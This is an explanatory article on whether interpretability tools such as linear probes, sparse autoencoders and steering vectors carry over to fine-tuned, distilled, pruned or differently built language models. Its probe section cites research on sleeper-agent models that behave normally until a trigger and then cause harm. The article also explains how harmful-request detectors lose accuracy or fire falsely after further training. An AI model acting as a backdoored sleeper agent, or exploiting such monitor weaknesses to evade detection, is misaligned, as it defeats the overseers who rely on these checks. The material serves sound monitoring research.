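# Portability of interpretability tools across AI models

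## What interpretability tools read and why a new model can break them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Its tools work on the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers have used them to build detectors for harmful requests, find single vectors that make a chat model refuse, and split a layer's activity into thousands of parts that a person can name.

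Most of these tools fit only one model. According to *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually build a tool for one model, mostly from labelled examples, and start from scratch for the next, so a finding about one model's internals is no evidence about any other. New models also arrive quickly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used four base models (models after pretraining and before any further training), and each had at least two successors within months. An auditor with a working detector has to know whether it still works on the next model or whether they must repeat the labelling and fitting.

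### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and token it computes a list of numbers, called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer computes an output from the current list and adds it back, so the list at any point is the sum of the token's starting list and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is the residual stream, and most interpretability tools work on it. Its length, the model's width, is 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 5,120 in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

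An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract one average activation from another. For example, a direction for harmfulness is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless requests. The dot product of a new activation with this direction (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results) is a score that tends to be higher for harmful requests.

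Linear classifiers cannot detect some properties. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, constructed artificial activations that encode two yes-or-no facts and fitted a linear classifier to detect whether the facts agreed. Its accuracy stayed at 50%, while a classifier that could also multiply coordinates together got every case right.

### Four kinds of tool

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To fit one, researchers run the model on labelled inputs, perhaps a few hundred prompts marked safe or unsafe, and record the activation x at one layer for each. They then fit a list of weights w, one per coordinate of x, and an offset b. The probe scores a new input as w·x + b. The score stays the same if x moves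 at right angles to w, which matters when the model changes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on unlabelled activations, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models. Researchers freeze the model, collect activations from one layer over a large body of text, and train a small network to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, for instance 24,576 entries for a width of 768. Each entry, or feature, has one vector that determines how strongly it fires and another that is added to the sum. For each activation, the SAE produces a short list of active features with their strengths, plus a reconstruction of the activation. Researchers then interpret a feature by finding the inputs on which it is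 most active, or by intervening on the model along the feature's direction (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. They run the model on contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and add the result to the activations while the model generates text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes a version that uses a single pair of prompts from the more general version that uses many. Researchers must also choose how strongly to add the vector, and the right strength differs between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a multiple of each activation's length. Armstrong and colleagues measured strength relative to the typical length of a model's activations and looked for the smallest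 value at which a model's own refusal direction made it refuse half of a set of harmless requests. That value ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across the ten models where the method worked.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studies circuits made up of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's activation separately. To find a circuit, researchers need a task with expected answers and a measure of performance. In one standard task, the model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing the activations on every connection outside it with activations from a different, misleading input. If the model still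 performs as before, the circuit is faithful. The result is a list of components and the connections between them, which are often less than 5% of the model's connections.

### Four ways the model can change

The mildest change is to a later checkpoint, which is the same network after more steps of the same training run. A fine-tuned version starts from finished weights and trains on new data, such as conversations. A distilled version is a fine-tuned one whose new data come from a stronger model. All of these keep the old model's width and layers, and they start with its coordinates. How far training then moves those coordinates varies a good deal. Tsatsos found that in some checkpoints whose only further training was reinforcement learning, activations were almost identical to the base model's (a mean cosine of at least 0.9998 per prompt, where 1 means the same direction). That change was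 too small to test whether any probe keeps working after it.

A larger model in the same family often shares a developer and training data with the smaller one, but it normally starts from its own random weights and is usually wider and deeper. A tool built for layer 16 of a 32-layer model has no obvious matching layer in an 80-layer one.

Models with different architectures have different parts. Mamba is a family of language models that carry information from token to token in a running state and have no attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Universality* that Mamba also has hardly any counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's MLPs. A circuit defined by particular attention heads cannot be specified for such a model, but a linear probe or an SAE can still be used, since both need only a list of numbers at some layer.

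### Why a vector from one model means nothing in another

Different widths block any direct reuse. A probe with 4,096 weights has no dot product with an activation of 5,120 numbers.

Even between models of equal width, a probe can fail to transfer because the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if a model has width 2 and its first number grows with the harmfulness of a request, a probe with weights (1, 0) detects harm. After a 90-degree rotation, the second number grows with harmfulness instead, so the probe reads a number unrelated to harm even though the model's outputs are the same. *ARO* (2026) shows that this symmetry remains exact with RMSNorm, which many current transformers use to rescale their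 activations. Training from fresh random weights settles on one of these equivalent arrangements more or less by chance.

In trained models, however, individual coordinates are somewhat special, according to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, because Adam rescales each dimension separately. This does not make the old probe work on a new model. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so which ones become special still depends on the random start.

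Lee and Kondor worked out how much last-layer activations can differ between two models that produce the same outputs. Suppose the models have final activations of equal width and give identical scores to every possible next token on every input. Under mild conditions (the activations fill the whole space and the output matrices have full rank), one model's activations are an invertible linear function of the other's, plus a constant shift if the output layer has offsets: h′ = Ah + c. A probe with weights w and offset b on the first model then has an exact counterpart on the second, with weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′·c, which gives every input the same score. Real models never agree perfectly, but the paper also proves an approximate version. The bigger limitation is that most tools read the middle layers, where Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the relation need not have this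 simple form.

An experiment on much simpler models found that two models can share much of their geometry even when their raw vectors look unrelated. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on some 20,000 shared words. The average cosine between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01, about what two random vectors would give. They then described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words within its own set, which discards the coordinates and keeps the angles, and the average cosine rose to 0.86.

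### Three ways to carry a tool over

Reuse unchanged means applying the fitted tool to the new model with the tool's weights and layer kept the same. This takes almost no work, but it makes sense only when the new model inherits the original model's coordinates. In practice, that means later checkpoints and successors (models made by training a given model further).

To reuse a tool through a map, researchers run both models on the same prompts, which need no labels. They then fit a matrix that turns one model's activations into the other's and use it to convert the tool. A matrix between widths of 4,096 and 5,120 has about 21 million entries, so its quality depends on the text that researchers fit it on. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) converted probes, steering vectors and whole SAEs this way in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

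The third option is to rebuild the tool by the same recipe. Researchers collect activations from the new model and fit the tool again, so only the method and the data carry over. A rebuilt probe may work very well, but its success is new evidence about the new model, and the old probe contributed only the idea.

A scientific finding can hold in two models even when no tool transfers between them. Wang and colleagues trained separate SAEs on a small transformer, Pythia-160M, and on a Mamba model of the same width, 768. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated best with it. These best correlations averaged 0.74, against 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts. The two architectures therefore seem to learn many of the same features, though no tool was moved from one to the other. Conversely, a tool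 can transfer without establishing a shared finding. A probe for harmful requests may keep its accuracy on a new model because it picks up alarming words, in which case its accuracy is little evidence of how either model represents harm.

### Measuring what a tool loses

The usual measure for detectors is AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

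For SAEs, the measure is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses. It is the sum of the squared distances between each activation and its reconstruction, divided by the sum of the squared distances between each activation and the average activation. A perfect SAE would score 0, one that always returned the average would score 1, and a bad one can score above 1. The measure does not show whether the names that people gave to the features still fit.

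To see how rotating a model's activations affects a probe, we can start with the probe's performance before the rotation. In a simple example, the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds with the same spread in every direction, and their centres lie 3 standard deviations apart. The probe scores each request by its position along the line between the centres, so the scores for the two classes form two bell curves 3 standard deviations apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one also follows a bell curve, with mean 3 and standard deviation √2 in the same units. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

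If the line between the centres in the new model points 30 degrees away from the old one, the old probe measures only the part of the separation along its own line. That part is cos 30° = 0.87 of the total, or 2.6 standard deviations, and the probe's AUC falls to 0.967.

| Angle between old and new line | Separation along the old probe (standard deviations) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
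| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 0.933 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 |

The loss grows slowly at small rotations and steeply at larger ones. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees in real successors, which fall in the range where it grows slowly. But two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a degree or two of perpendicular, so a probe moved without conversion to an independently trained model should perform close to chance. The formula assumes round clouds, which real ones are not, and Tsatsos uses it only as a reference point.

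A probe can also fail without any change in its AUC. With the alarm threshold halfway between the two clouds, the original probe catches 93% of harmful requests and flags 7% of harmless ones. If further training shifts every activation by 1.5 standard deviations towards the harmful side, the AUC is still 0.983 because the ranking is unchanged, but the probe now flags half of all harmless requests.

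The same 30-degree rotation affects other tools more. Suppose an SAE feature used to capture all the variation along one line. After the line rotates, the old feature recovers cos² 30° = 0.75 of that variation and leaves 0.25 unexplained, ignoring offsets and whatever the other features pick up. A steering vector still has a component of 0.87 of its length along the new line, but it also has a perpendicular component of half its length, which may affect something else.

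## Sparse autoencoders reused on a model's fine-tuned version

Training an SAE takes much more compute than training a probe. In 2024, researchers training SAEs on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used activations from 800 million tokens of text for a single layer. Popular open models have many fine-tuned versions, and few people have the resources to train a new SAE for each. Applying the base model's SAE unchanged to the chat version avoids this extra training.

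### What an SAE computes and how researchers test it

For an activation x, an SAE computes a list of feature strengths f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, the decoder matrix D has one column per feature, and a and b are offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so feature i fires only when the dot product of x with row i of E exceeds −aᵢ. Training minimises

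L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on every active feature, and λ sets how heavy it is. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe a loophole in this loss: halving every strength and doubling every column of D leaves the reconstruction as it was and halves the charge. Trainers therefore fix the length of each column at 1, or multiply each strength by the length of its column. Many newer SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, drop the charge and simply keep the k largest strengths for each activation, setting the others to zero.

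Unexplained variance treats all errors alike, but the model may depend heavily on a small part of x. The splice test measures that dependence. Researchers run the model on ordinary text up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation at every token with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They then measure the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With H for the normal loss, H_SAE for the loss after splicing and H₀ for the loss when they replace the activations with zeros, the share of performance that the SAE recovers is

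(H_SAE − H₀) / (H − H₀).

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeros scores 0%.

Replacing activations with zeros is a very weak baseline. In Mistral-7B it gives a loss of 10.37, which is ln 32,000, the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The chat version's normal loss on general text is 1.70. An SAE that severely degraded the model by raising this loss to 2.57 would still score 90%, so differences of a fraction of a percentage point near the top can matter.

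### Base SAEs on chat models

An early test from July 2024 used three open models, each with a base and a chat version: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. The researchers trained a separate SAE on a middle layer of each of the six networks, using the Pile, a public collection of mostly non-conversational text. They then spliced each base SAE into the matching chat model and compared it with the chat model's own SAE.

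| Chat model | SAE trained on | Performance recovered | Unexplained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat version | 99.01% | 0.31 | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | base version | 98.85% | 0.39 | 126 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat version | 95.75% | 0.24 | 27 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base version | 97.64% | 0.41 | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat version | 99.40% | 0.21 | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base version | 25.32% | 15.99 | 219 |

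On Mistral-7B, the reused SAE did almost as well on the splice test as the chat model's own SAE, raising the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 1.80 rather than 1.78. However, its reconstructions were noticeably worse, and it used a quarter more active features.

The Qwen result is odder, because the base SAE reconstructed the activations worse but recovered more performance. Chat training had made this model worse at predicting general text (a loss of 2.99, against 2.29 for the base model), and the base SAE may have moved the activations back towards values that predict such text better. On users' prompts, which chat models are not trained to predict, the base SAE recovered 104% of the performance, meaning that the chat model predicted the prompts better from the reconstructions than from its own activations. A high score on these prompts therefore does not show that the reconstructions were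 faithful.

The table's figures exclude a small group of tokens whose activations are many times longer than usual. In the Mistral chat model, these are about 0.2% of tokens, and nearly all are line breaks or the marker that opens a text. The base SAE reconstructs them badly, and because the error is squared, they dominate the average. Including them raises the base SAE's unexplained variance from 0.39 to 0.68 on Mistral and from 0.41 to 2.60 on Qwen, but barely changes the results for the chat models' own SAEs.

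The researchers largely fixed this by training the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million activations from the chat model, less than 1% of the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch. Unexplained variance fell to 0.35 with the outliers included, compared with 0.31 for the chat model's own SAE. They did not check whether the adjusted features were as easy to interpret as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

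On Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed even without the outliers. It raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and its reconstructions were about 16 times worse than always returning the average activation. The researchers found that the weights of the base and chat versions differ far more than in other fine-tuned models, and took this to be the cause. They made this comparison after seeing the failure and on a single model, so it does not establish how large a difference is too large. A follow-up by others fits this explanation. In a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the average cosine between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.66, and the base SAE failed there too. In a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems, the cosines were close to 1 and the base SAE kept working. Comparing activations only requires running both models on the same text, so it is an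 easy first check before reusing an SAE.

Later Gemma models do not share the problem. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models, two sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on three layers of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of web text. They then separated the effects of two changes that the 2024 test had left mostly unexamined. Moving from web text to conversations within the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added only 2 to 3%. Most of the total increase of 7 to 8% therefore came from the change in text and would occur even without fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which the researchers attributed to the large amount of conversation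 in those models' pretraining data.

New SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the reused ones. This probably understates how well a new SAE can do, since the new SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

### Why a feature's label may not survive

Earlier work attributed successful transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues studied tokens where the activations differ, with a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the base and chat models on identical text. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them, the base SAE's reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAE captured something specific to the chat model. It did so with a partly different set of features from those active on the base model. The overlap between the two sets (the number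 of features in both divided by the number in either) was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per token, this means that between 18 and 67 were shared.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly keeps the old features and changes when they fire. Their experiment lacks a baseline for the numbers it reports. TopK keeps only the 100 strongest features, so a small shift in an activation can swap many features near the cut-off, and two base-model activations with a cosine similarity of 0.9 might share just as few features.

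Their study of refusals gives more direct evidence of drift. In Gemma-2-2B, they looked for the features that fire much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. Only 5 of the 64 strongest features were the same in both. Combinations of the chat model's features had much more influence on whether it refused than combinations of the base model's features. The chat model's features were already in the dictionary before chat training, but a researcher who had studied only the base model would have picked out the wrong ones.

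People label a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature by the inputs that activate it, and a label assigned in the base model may not fit the fine-tuned model. Suppose a feature is labeled "violent crime" because it activates on news reports about violent crime in the base model. In the chat model, the same vector might activate on any request the model is about to decline, including requests for medical advice. The SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly in both models, because its loss depends on the vectors and their strengths, not on what they represent. An alarm built on the feature would then flag refusals as violence. Alternatively, the feature could still represent violence, and the chat model could have learned to connect refusals with violence. Low overlap between the inputs that activate the feature in the two models is compatible with either explanation. Telling them apart requires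 examining the inputs that activate the feature in the chat model, which takes much less compute than training a new SAE.

The follow-up on the Mistral version fine-tuned for maths ran a similar test on a sample of up to 1,000 features. It measured each feature's strength on the same text in both models and found an average correlation of 0.96. In the Gemma version trained on Python code, the average was 0.39, although about a tenth of the features still had correlations above 0.8. Because the test used general web text, it provides little evidence about how features behave on the maths problems where fine-tuning changed the model most.

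The splice test can also miss the complete failure of an individual feature. A feature for a rare kind of dangerous request might fire on one token in 100,000. Even if losing it removed everything the layer contributes on those tokens, the recovered share would drop by only 0.001 percentage points.

### Reuse after pruning

Developers also change finished models by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero to save memory. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied published SAEs for two Gemma models to pruned versions of those models without retraining the SAEs. They used two pruning methods: magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. The table shows the SAEs' reconstruction results alongside the models' perplexity,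 which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

| Model | Pruning | Unexplained variance of the reused SAE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% magnitude | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% Wanda | 0.283 | 489 |
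| Gemma 2 2B | 50% Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50% magnitude | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs up to 50% sparsity. The Gemma 3 results are weak support for this, because the perplexity figures show that 50% pruning ruined the model's ability to predict text. The SAE still reconstructed the pruned model's activations accurately, which is further evidence that reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to what activations mean.

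Gemma 3's very low figures may also be partly an artefact. The published SAE leaves only 0.011 of the variance unexplained with about 11 active features. Borobia and colleagues rescaled the activations to unit variance and trained their own SAEs on the unpruned model, and these left 0.367 unexplained with 64 active features. Perhaps a few coordinates with very large variance dominate the unscaled measure, so an SAE that reconstructs them accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the others poorly.

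The Gemma 2 result looks weaker but is better evidence. Pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity only from 410 to 489 and unexplained variance from 0.267 to 0.283. The starting perplexity is unusually high, perhaps because the tests used short passages. At 50% pruning, unexplained variance reached 0.373, a much larger loss than chat training caused in the experiments of Galichin and colleagues. Of the three models in the study, Llama 3.2 1B was the least affected by Wanda, with perplexity rising from 17.7 to 20.9 after 30% pruning, but the study tested published SAEs only on the Gemma models.

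### Two SAEs for the same model differ too

Reusing an SAE at least keeps its features matched across the two models, since feature 4,012 is the same vector in both. Training a new SAE loses this match, and the change in the model is only part of the reason. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights.

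Two SAEs don't list their features in the same order, so comparing them starts with pairing the features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The share was 30% for two SAEs with 131,000 features on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for two with 32,000 features on Pythia-160M. The threshold is fairly generous, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one feature recovers only about half of the variation along the other.

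Features found in only one SAE can still be interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature fired. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, fired on fragments of longer words. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of features still appeared in only one SAE.

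If an auditor trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, and finds a deception feature only in the chat model's SAE, chat training may have created the feature, or the base model's SAE may have missed it because of its seed. Training another SAE on the base model with a different seed would show how much difference seeds alone make. Another remedy is a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models.

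The seed problem also weakens some reports of success. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed, which probably explains some of the matches an earlier paper found between features at neighbouring layers. The same doubt applies to a second experiment by Borobia and colleagues, in which they trained new SAEs on pruned models and matched them against the unpruned model's SAE. At low sparsity, 50 to 80% of features matched, compared with 1 to 4% between SAEs trained with different seeds on one model. They used seed 0 for the reference SAE, and if the new SAEs started from the same weights, that accounts for part of the match. It might also explain their most surprising finding, that rarely active features survive pruning best. In Gemma 3 after 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared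 with 15% of the most active fifth. Features that seldom fire get few updates in training, so they stay close to their initial weights.

### Predicting and improving stability

Instead of comparing SAEs in pairs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another training run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each feature, meaning a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them.

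The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them hurt the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their labels mostly described pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation, whereas stable features more often stood for phrases and broader meanings. Unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane every time but divided it up differently. Any two axes describe a plane equally well, so the data don't determine which pair an SAE learns, much as a transformer's outputs don't determine the coordinates of its residual stream.

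Automatic labelling also gave high scores to many features of SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, but few of those features reappeared across seeds. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Stability depends a good deal on how people train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls with a larger dictionary or more active features and rises with longer training. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of features were stable in SAEs trained with the older ReLU loss, at about the same number of active features, but these SAEs left 17% of the variance unexplained, against 11% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by pooling features from many runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE, but the method required training all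 the earlier SAEs.

Three other approaches try to avoid that cost or reduce the dictionary to a dependable core:

- Brzozowski and Chung force the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1, the value a lone feature needs to reconstruct an activation exactly. On Gemma 2 2B this brought the dictionaries of different seeds closer together, with no extra setting to tune.
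- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M the share of strictly matched features among those still in use rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, which means that the number of shared features went from fewer than 330 to about 600.
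- Martin-Linares and Ling, in *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly train an SAE and keep the features that contribute most to predicting the next token. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 features remained from a dictionary of about 65,000.

These percentages are hard to compare across papers. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features at one layer of Pythia-70M were stable across three seeds. Jedryszek and Crook found under 2% at the same layer without the penalty. Lim and colleagues compared only decoder columns and let several features share a partner, while Jedryszek and Crook also required the encoder rows to agree.

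Lim and colleagues also asked whether one training run is enough to tell which features are stable. They fitted a classifier to six measurements, such as how often a feature fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. It separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. The best single measurement was how close a feature's decoder column lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

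This classifier can itself be reused on other models because its six measurements do not depend on the model's width. When fitted on Pythia-70M, it reached an AUC of 0.82 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.83 for a classifier fitted on Pythia-410M. On GPT-2 its AUC was 0.41, worse than guessing, because one measurement varied 142 times as much there as in Pythia-70M and outweighed the other five. Rescaling the measurements to GPT-2's averages and spreads, which needs no labels, raised the AUC to 0.77, compared with 0.82 for a classifier fitted on GPT-2.

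## Linear probes reused on a model's successors

Reusing a linear probe saves little compute, but it mostly spares an auditor from collecting new labelled examples, choosing a layer and checking the result.

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported early evidence that probes can remain useful beyond the model they were fitted on. They studied "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to cause harm. To detect the trigger, they used the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting prompts. According to Tsatsos, these directions worked well across sleeper agents with different hidden goals, as long as the agents came from the same base model. They did not work across base models, which do not share coordinates. Later experiments have tested how much further training a successor's inherited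 coordinates can withstand.

### A harmful-request probe on eight successors

In a single-author preprint, Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two of its model's successors. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

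The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer, averaged over the last 8 tokens of the prompt. The labelled prompts came from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both classes use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt with their unsafe counterparts, and tested the probe only on groups it had not been fitted on. When he moved the probe to a successor, he kept the same layer and rescaled each coordinate using the base model's averages and spreads.

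| Base model (probe's AUC on it) | Successor | Rotation | AUC of base model's probe | AUC of successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
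| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The probe worked about as well on the successors as on their base models: its AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This was still 0.006 to 0.033 below the AUC of a probe fitted on the successor itself. Safe and unsafe prompts are slightly easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, and the reused probe captures only part of that improvement.

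These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. There are only 450 prompts, and any two of the eight test runs share most of their training data, so the reported error bars are too narrow. Even these error bars allow for a loss of up to 0.045 on the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The main reason to believe the result is that it holds in all four families.

Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too much, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 toxic prompts. The base models' probes had AUCs between 0.669 and 0.840, and moving them to the successors changed AUC by between −0.015 and +0.053. Reuse reduced performance more on this benchmark for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, where the old probe scored about 0.06 below the successor's own probe.

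### Why the rotation costs so little

The rotations in the table are angles between the two models' directions for harmfulness. Tsatsos calls these safety directions and measures them after rescaling the coordinates. If the activations in each class were spread equally in all directions, the old probe would keep a share of the separation between classes equal to the cosine of the angle. That cosine is 0.82 to 0.86 for the distilled models.

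To measure how much of the separation the old probe actually kept, Tsatsos converted each AUC back into a separation in standard deviations, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC). On the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe's AUC of 0.875 corresponds to a separation of 1.63 and the model's own probe's 0.881 to 1.67, so the old probe kept 98%. Across all four distilled models it kept between 88% and 98%, always more than predicted from the angle.

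Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot change the score. This explanation is enough only if activations within each class spread more widely in some directions than in others. Suppose the two classes are 3 standard deviations apart along the probe's line, and further training adds a difference of 1.73, in the same units, along a second line at right angles to it. The direction between the class centres turns by 30 degrees, but the old probe's scores do not change. If activations within each class spread equally along both lines, a new probe can combine the two differences and reach a separation of √(3² + 1.73²) = 3.46. The old probe then keeps 3/3.46 = 87% of that separation, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. If activations within each class spread four times as widely along the second line, the difference there is small relative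 to the spread. A new probe reaches only √(3² + (1.73/4)²) = 3.03, and the old one keeps 99% of that. Real activations probably have many such noisy directions. Rescaling each coordinate separately does not remove them, because coordinates vary together.

Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it is based on four distilled models. On two of the four chat models, the probe kept slightly less than the cosine predicts.

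The rotation does not seem specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The angle also did not predict which probes would lose accuracy. The four distilled models had rotations of 30 to 35 degrees and AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010, while the two smallest rotations, of about 17 degrees, came with AUC gains of 0.027 and 0.006. An auditor therefore learns little from the angle alone and has to test the old probe on labelled prompts from the new model.

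### How much of the probe's signal is in the words

Some evidence suggests that probes merely pick up alarming words. Cheng Wang and others (2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that classifiers based on word counts did just as well. Tsatsos therefore trained a classifier using only counts of short character sequences in each prompt. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

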